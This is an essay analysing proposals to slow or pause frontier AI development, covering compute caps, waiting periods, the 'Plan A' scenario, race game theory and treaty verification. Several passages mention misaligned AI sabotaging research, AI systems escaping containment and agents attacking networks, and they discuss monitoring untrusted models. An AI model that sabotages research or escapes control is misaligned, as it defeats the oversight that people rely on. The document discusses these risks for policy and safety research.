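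Sunstein's argument about options implies that uncertainty favours caution most clearly when a mistake would be permanent and waiting would teach people something. It is hard to judge whether waiting would teach them enough. Bostrom's model of testing assumes it would. But if Westover is right that nobody yet knows what a convincing safety argument would look like, the most useful thing to learn during a delay might be how to recognise one. If five years of delay would bring researchers no closer to knowing how, their present uncertainty would be a much weaker reason to wait, although a high average risk could still be a good reason.

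## Does slowing down lower the total risk?

If researchers learned nothing during a five-year delay, the world would be no safer at the end of it and might be more dangerous. The value of a delay depends on how fast safety improves in the meantime and on what else could go wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After a five-year delay, the risk would be 11.8%. If other dangers that superintelligence could have prevented added 0.2% a year, the total would be about 12.7%, still well below 20%. But if research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the total would be 19.8%, and the delay would have barely reduced it. A delay could also end in a hurried race. If that race carried a 40% risk, the delay would lower the total only if the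 chance of such a race was below about 27%, even if research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

### What extra time could buy

Carlsmith lists three abilities that people need to develop advanced AI safely: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding development back when safety requires it. More time could improve all three. Researchers could work on alignment for longer before stronger systems arrived. Evaluators could see more warning signs like the Hugging Face break-in while the systems were still weak enough to stop. Governments could pass laws, train inspectors and build the equipment to monitor data centres.

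Slowing the use of AI in AI research might have a further benefit. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest that companies could do this by using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. That would delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. It would also give people more time with each generation of AI to do safety research and improve institutions.

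### How a delay could backfire

The most common worry is that developers would stockpile chips during a pause and make a sudden jump when it ended. If the stock doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times as much hardware as at the start. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, progress would be faster later only if the restriction ended or failed suddenly and progress could largely catch up with where it would have been.

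Governments could reduce the danger by lifting limits gradually, which is part of the appeal of pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to flattening a curve. He thinks it would be a blunder to pause and then restart from a worse position, but he also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

A delay could also pass the lead to less careful developers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that work might move to less cooperative states or continue in secret. A government might exempt national security work from its ban, which would push AI towards military uses with less public oversight.

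There are ways to limit this risk. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) recommends that a company pause capability research on its own, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others don't follow. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, so giving up a few months' lead in research would matter less than it seems. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

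During a pause, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and the misuse of existing AI. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. A pause could also last too long. Bostrom suggests people might say "not today" each time the launch date arrived, like a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. But Grace thinks people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits.

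In some of these cases the pause fails, for example because work continues elsewhere. Supporters of a pause could correctly reply that such failures don't show that slowing AI down is harmful, but a failed attempt to pause might make the race worse.

The dangers also depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are currently only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban with effective inspections could avoid some of those risks, but it might become permanent, or its enforcement might grow into a worldwide totalitarian system. Bostrom also considers a middle course, in which the US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period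 and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

### How much delay the current proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of such policies with a computer model that forecasts when AI will reach various milestones. Lifland used it in December 2026 to assess Amodei's proposed waiting period, during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model to improve future models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long such a period would delay superintelligence.

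| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies might be able to make many small improvements without waiting. For the 14-day figures, Lifland assumes the wait continues throughout the period when AI is taking over its own development.

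The wait delays the later milestones by more than its own length, probably because each late model also delays the next one. These delays are still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time.

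In the model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run has a much smaller effect, a median delay of two to three days. The main reason is that the company's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime, so the training run can start with six more weeks of progress behind it. The postponement also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to one model after another. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

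The same problem has influenced the design of waiting periods. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum user annawang (2026) proposes letting a company continue training a model during the wait but allowing employees to use it only for safety tests, because blocking the training as well would let better algorithms accumulate.

The two or three days measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic still had six weeks to improve its security before training the next model, and that work could be valuable even if the model arrives almost on schedule.

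All these dates are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, a far bigger change than any delay in the table. But a model can be wrong about a date and still be roughly right about how much a policy would postpone it.

### Limiting the computing power for AI research

A company could slow down more by giving its researchers less computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that a company use at most 15% of its computing power to make AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. They estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves AI) by a year.

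Companies would log every computing job, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen say that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%.

Classifying research would also be difficult. Work that improves both safety and capability would count towards the cap, so a company might cut some useful safety research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid judging what counts as safety. Companies would have to spend at least 25% of their computing power on research whose code and results they published, with limited exceptions, and 70% on serving customers, leaving 5% for everything else. Few companies would want to give away a valuable new method,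 so they would have less reason to disguise capability research as safety work.

It is unclear how much a cap would slow progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, would also grow half as fast. But that assumes AI can't keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone, which is the process a cap is meant to slow. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to the early stage of training that developers used in two well-known models. The computing power needed for the more demanding ones doubled each year, but he concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow such innovation dramatically.

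In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap works immediately and a waiting period has more long-term benefits. Larsen and Dean don't think a year's delay would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the delay to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A.

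### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

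1. **Control new chips.** The US and China order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors.
2. **Find the old ones.** Sales records and the size of data centres help them trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips.
3. **Watch how people use them.** They move the chips to data centres that the other country can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take one to two years to develop.
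4. **Raise a shared limit.** From the early 2030s, companies train stronger AI under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.
5. **Stop at the level of top human experts.** In the mid-2030s, development pauses while AI systems of that level work on alignment inside secure data centres.
6. **Hand over some final decisions.** Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, AI gets the last word on matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human governments still make everyday policy.

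The fifth step requires people to get useful work out of AI systems they don't fully trust. The plan relies on containment, with other AI systems and people watching for sabotage. According to the plan, this could work for systems at the level of human geniuses but not for superintelligence. The escapes by OpenAI's systems in 2026 are a reason for doubt, although the plan would allow years to build better defences.

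Even during the slowdown, the authors expect the economy to grow by tens or even hundreds of percent a year, because human-level AI could already do most white-collar work. Governments would share the gains through a yearly payment to every citizen, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. They would confine the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor, to prevent an economic arms race.

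If these forecasts are right, people would get cures for many diseases well before superintelligence, so a delay would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's basic models imply. If human-level AI brought only ordinary growth, a ten-year delay would lead to many more deaths. Alexander accepts that he is wrong about everything if AI is on track for only modest innovations.

The plan lasts no longer because agreements tend to fail. Alexander points out that two successive American–Russian nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous military AI, which the authors estimate would take somewhat more than a decade. Better algorithms would eventually make such projects possible on a university's computers.

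### Plan A, Plan B and Plan S

Plan S is a full halt along the lines of the treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted. Under Plan B, which Lifland would accept as a fallback if talks with China failed, the United States would slow its own AI development and try to slow China's. He would prefer either Plan A or Plan S.

Plan A is not clearly better than Plan S. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone replying on behalf of the authors called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". One critic understood them to prefer Plan A partly because they couldn't see what people would do differently with the extra time. The critic would use that time to raise human intelligence, since alignment may be too hard for people as they are now. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, thinks raising the whole population's intelligence would be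 almost impossible within 30 years, and that a smaller group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

Another critic objected that controlling large data centres isn't enough, because a researcher could publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research. Defenders answered that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and one estimated that about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Barnett's findings suggest that this estimate may be too high, at least for the kind of innovation he studied.

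The authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. This seems a serious problem for both Plan S and Plan A, because either treaty becomes very hard to verify once superintelligence no longer needs many chips.

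One supporter of the project preferred a variant that heavily restricts the chip supply and lets algorithms improve more freely. They thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave fewer chips for a sudden jump if the deal collapsed, but also less AI for the economy and for alignment research.

### Time or stronger models?

Much of this disagreement is about what holds safety research back. The research might need time for people to think, stronger models to study and use, or more computing power, and each of these would justify a different kind of delay.

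| What safety research lacks most | When delay helps | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At any stage, and the longer the better | Plan S, or an early pause |
| Stronger models | After those models exist | Fast development and a late pause |
| Computing power | Perhaps not at all | More computing power for safety research |

Bostrom leans towards stronger models, because he expects a burst of safety progress once they exist. The critic who wanted less sharing of research disagrees, and thinks the most promising alignment work is theoretical and won't benefit much from large computers for decades. Plan A is a compromise that slows development now but uses human-level AI to do most of the alignment research.

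The best time to pause also depends on how dangerous it is to study a strong system. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk a year with today's models or 40% a year with a much stronger one. A two-year pause now would reduce the risk to about 18%, and a two-year pause later would reduce it to 7.2%. But if the strong system had more than about a 6% chance each year of causing a catastrophe while researchers studied it, the early pause would be safer. These figures are invented, but they show why faster progress with stronger models isn't enough to justify pausing later.

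In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) makes the best case that computing power is the bottleneck. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If it shifts computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. New capabilities still arrive on the same dates. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

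This challenges the view that safety requires slower progress, but the model has a deadline for every new capability, so it can't show what a ten-year slowdown would achieve. It also assumes that more computing power produces useful safety knowledge. Even a 14% risk would exceed most proposed risk ceilings.

Companies could test these explanations by giving similar safety teams the same problems but different models, and seeing whether the teams with stronger models make more progress. Anthropic's waiting period offers an opportunity, because safety researchers can use a new model while capability researchers can't. Companies could also vary how much computing power each team gets, or check whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. If most of the methods stopped working, years of research on weak models would be worth much less.

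Someone would still have to measure safety progress, and counting papers or fixed bugs wouldn't be enough. A better test would be to hide deliberately misaligned models among normal ones and measure how many each team could find. If teams with five-year-old models kept getting better at finding them, the case for an early delay would be much stronger. If teams improved only when they got a stronger model, it would make more sense to save most of the delay for later, provided researchers could contain the stronger model while studying it.

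## Would rival companies and states accept restraint?

A slowdown like Plan A works only if both the US and China keep to it. If only one slows down, the less careful country may build superintelligence first, so each government has to guess what the other will do.

The table below gives the expected payoffs for two equally advanced states, with State A's first in each cell. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth 100, losing it safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each state.

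| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| **A races** | 57, 6 | 27.5, 27.5 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (57 rather than 50) or races (27.5 rather than 6). The same is true for B, so both race and get 27.5 each, although each would get 50 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* finds the same structure in the common argument that "if we don't build it, they will", but disputes that the real race has it.

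The dilemma disappears if catastrophe is bad enough. If catastrophe means a loss of 300 instead of 100, racing against a pausing rival has an expected value of only 33, so a state would rather pause too.

### When a pause serves both sides

These payoffs follow from the formulas in a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Most of the researchers are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. They model only two states because so few have the chips and the talent. Each state either races or pauses, and four quantities determine which is better:

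- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if losing safely is just as good as winning;
- the cost of catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win;
- uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, σ.

A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15% chance of ending in a catastrophe that harms both sides. If the states are equal and σ is 0.1, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

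The catastrophe threshold is the value of C above which a state does better to pause. It depends on what the rival does:

If the rival pauses: C = (W / r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If the rival races: C = ((1 − r) × W / r) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Here r is the risk from racing (0.15), B is the speed gained by racing (r/σ), and L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. For equal states in a winner-takes-all race, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. Above a ratio of 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. This holds even for a state that cares only about itself, because it still loses if its own AI escapes control.

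Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds", according to which choices are stable. The examples follow from their formulas.

| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C = 1 |
| Trust | Each does what it expects the other to do | Equal states, C = 3 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, C = 10 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader with an 88% chance of winning, C = 2 |

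In the Subversion example, the leader pauses even though this lowers its chance of winning to 62%, because its victory would then be safe. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In the Trust example, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause too.

A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the winner promises to share the benefits, the thresholds for equal states fall to 0.8 and 5.9. *Against racing to AGI* similarly notes that losing is much less frightening if AI doesn't give the winner a decisive advantage, and adds that the case for racing assumes somebody else is racing or soon will be.

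The model is too optimistic about pausing alone. A state that "pauses" in the model keeps an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races, so it is still developing AI, only slowly and carefully. If pausing meant stopping altogether, the state could never win, and its restraint wouldn't prevent a catastrophe caused by the rival. By the same formulas, it would always do better to race if its rival raced, however bad the catastrophe. Trust is therefore a more plausible hope than Safe Harmony for a real halt.

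### If the two sides disagree about the risk

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on the 5% median in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers and on an earlier survey's 31% estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome. Their figure is a reasonable compromise, but neither survey covered a race between two states. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause removes all the risk. If careful development still had a 5% risk, racing would add only ten percentage points.

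The governments' beliefs matter more than the researchers'. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work, but their formulas allow a rough test. The formulas tie the speed gained by racing to its risk, but two governments can disagree about how dangerous the same race is. The table below therefore keeps the speed fixed and changes only the believed risk.

| Believed risk from racing | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
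|---|---|---|
| 5% | C above 6.8 | C above 32 |
| 15% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 30% | C above 0.3 | C above 3.1 |

Suppose both states think catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good, but one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 5%. The more worried state would pause if its rival did. But it expects its rival to race regardless, so it races too, and one government's scepticism is enough to prevent the pause.

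Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving in the right direction. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. Both are good evidence of concern but weak evidence of willingness to stop developing AI. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

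Real races also have more players and more moves than this model. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a pause harder, and note that a government facing an election may not act in its country's long-term interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, starts with a race and adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. Root finds that these shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

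### When the loser can start a war

The states in Roussel and colleagues' model can race or pause, but they can't attack each other. Alex Amadori and several co-authors allow for that in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which assumes that countries fail to agree on limits. Their argument has four steps:

1. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing.
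2. A large enough lead would let it overpower every other country.
3. If a trailing country can see this coming, it will realise that waiting only makes its position worse.
4. It therefore attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, which starts a war between great powers.

Smaller countries can do little about this or the other dangers of a race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold their parts of the chip supply chain, but Amadori and his co-authors expect the superpowers to replace them within a few years. Most others could only ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, avoids war, keeps control of its AI and respects their independence.

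The earlier model illustrates why a state that is behind in the race might be tempted to attack. If it has a 12% chance of winning and catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, its expected payoff is about −20. It would prefer any attack it expected to turn out better than that. A nuclear war would be far worse for most countries, so the temptation depends on whether leaders believe they can keep the fighting limited.

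Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three ways a preventive war over advanced AI could start and conclude that its probability is low in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent someone else's. If so, the leading country may be as likely to start a war as the countries behind it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, at the high end of expert estimates of the chance of preventive war.

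Simulation games give some support to the more pessimistic view. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running a game called Intelligence Rising. The main danger it describes is that countries that have fallen behind could launch catastrophic attacks when a rival is about to deploy transformative AI. People playing China's government tended to prioritize alignment, so games that China won were often relatively safe. But players face no real consequences for starting wars, and their assumptions about Beijing's priorities are poor evidence of what those priorities are.

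Even a small chance of war should make racing less attractive to both sides, including the leader. Amadori and his co-authors describe what happens without an agreement, so their model strengthens the case for one if governments believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the US take the more modest step of convincing its adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their existence even if its AI made that easy. A rival that believed this would have less reason to strike first. But the promise would be hard to believe, because the US would have to keep it when nobody could force it to.

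### Should one company stop alone?

Companies face a similar choice, and it caused a bitter argument among AI safety researchers in late 2026. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". It holds that a company or country that takes the danger seriously should stop even if others carry on, and that worried employees should quit whether they work on safety or on capabilities. His argument goes roughly as follows:

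1. A global pause offers the best chance of survival, but it will probably not happen.
2. Much of humanity's chance therefore depends on a fallback, which he calls Plan C. The careful companies build up a joint lead over the careless ones, pause together for as long as that lead lasts, and use the time to align AI that is almost superintelligent.
3. If the careful companies have already stopped, or their safety staff have quit, there is no lead to spend and nobody to spend it well.
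4. Stopping alone adds little or nothing to the chance of a global pause.
5. Careful companies should therefore support a global pause while staying in a position to carry out the fallback.

The fallback would gain little time. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if every American company joined the pause, it could last no longer than that without giving China the lead.

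Irving replied three days later that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. He defends a pause with conditions:

1. One company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too.
2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, so it can start without negotiating a common definition. It offers to revise the terms as others join.
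3. It moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

This answers Alexander's third step, because the company keeps its staff and gives up only part of its lead. Irving also disputes that a company will be more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause on its own. To keep such a promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

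As an invented example, suppose the world's risk of catastrophe is 18% if a careful company carries on and 12% if it stops and persuades the others to join. If nobody follows, the risk rises to 20% if the company quits for good, but only to 18.5% if it pauses briefly and then resumes. Quitting for good lowers the expected risk if the chance that others follow is above 25%, while a brief pause lowers it if that chance is above about 8%.

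Irving's own objection also applies to the last step of his plan. After pausing for a few months, the company has to decide whether its rivals are following, and the evidence will probably be ambiguous then too. The company could reduce this problem by announcing in advance how long it will wait and what it would accept as proof.

Alexander and Irving disagree less than their argument suggests. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Their main remaining disagreement is over whether one company should pause first.

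Others object to the fallback itself. Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that in practice it amounts to racing, because a company that considers itself the good one still hurries to build dangerous AI before anyone else. The two plans differ only if the company actually stops when its lead is about to run out, and Alexander accepts that it might not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people need a plan in case a global pause fails. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even that plan, and he thinks resignations clearly raise awareness. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew a huge audience, which supports Mowshowitz's point about awareness, but it is much harder to tell whether the post made a pause more likely.

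### What companies and governments have agreed

In June 2026, Anthropic called on developers to establish a way to slow or pause AI development if systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company warned that a unilateral slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going.

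On the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing that September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal at first. Public support commits a company to little, but it suggests that the leading developers no longer consider a slowdown unthinkable.

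After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, officials could use such a channel to explain that it was an accident. But it wouldn't show either government whether the other was training a more dangerous model.

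Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Even if the agreement were put in writing, it would limit how armies use AI but would not slow the development of superintelligence.

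In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the US to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that losing the race would be disastrous, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that belief makes a pause harder to achieve.

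Lifland recommends an American pause, partly to signal to China that the US is serious. This is close to Irving's conditional pause, but with countries instead of companies.

### What inspectors would have to show

Opponents of a pause often worry that China would agree to one and then cheat. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Alexander, the supporter of a pause accepts this concern as fair but complains that the opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral pause instead. The supporter also points out that both countries could keep running their existing chatbots during a pause.

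That would make a deal easier to accept but harder to check. Inspectors couldn't just look for data centres that were switched on. They would have to show that:

- they had found nearly all the advanced chips, since they can't rule out a secret project without knowing how many chips are missing;
- the chips they had found were serving customers and not training stronger models;
- better algorithms hadn't made the missing chips enough for a dangerous project;
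- they would discover any cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

With leads of 6 to 12 months, an inspection that discovered a secret project after a year might be too late.

Inspectors also need to avoid revealing too much. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be easier when neither side knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. In Amadori and colleagues' model, a clearly visible lead provokes an attack. The safest inspections would therefore show whether a country is training new models without revealing how good its existing ones are.

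How reliable the inspections must be depends on what each government believes about the risk. Suppose again that two equal states think catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good. Both have promised to pause, and if inspectors catch one of them cheating, both go back to racing on equal terms. By the same formulas, with the speed gained by racing again held fixed, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is:

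| Believed risk from racing | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | None |
| 5% | 47% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 0% | Even certain detection gives no reason to pause |

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% has no wish to cheat and needs inspections only to reassure it about its rival. One that puts the risk at 5% would keep the agreement if inspectors had about an even chance of catching it cheating. A government that sees no risk loses nothing when the race resumes, so it would need a reason to pause besides inspections, such as a share of the benefits or a threat to its trade.

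For companies, the limited ability to check and bind one another seems to be a bigger obstacle to restraint than their beliefs. Several of their leaders already describe the danger as serious and say they would slow down together, yet none has stopped for long. Beliefs may be the bigger obstacle for governments, since neither the US nor China has publicly accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. However, a serious accident could change a government's beliefs within weeks, whereas Plan A estimates that the monitoring equipment will take one to two years to develop. If governments don't start building it until they are frightened, they may want a pause but have no way to verify that others are complying.
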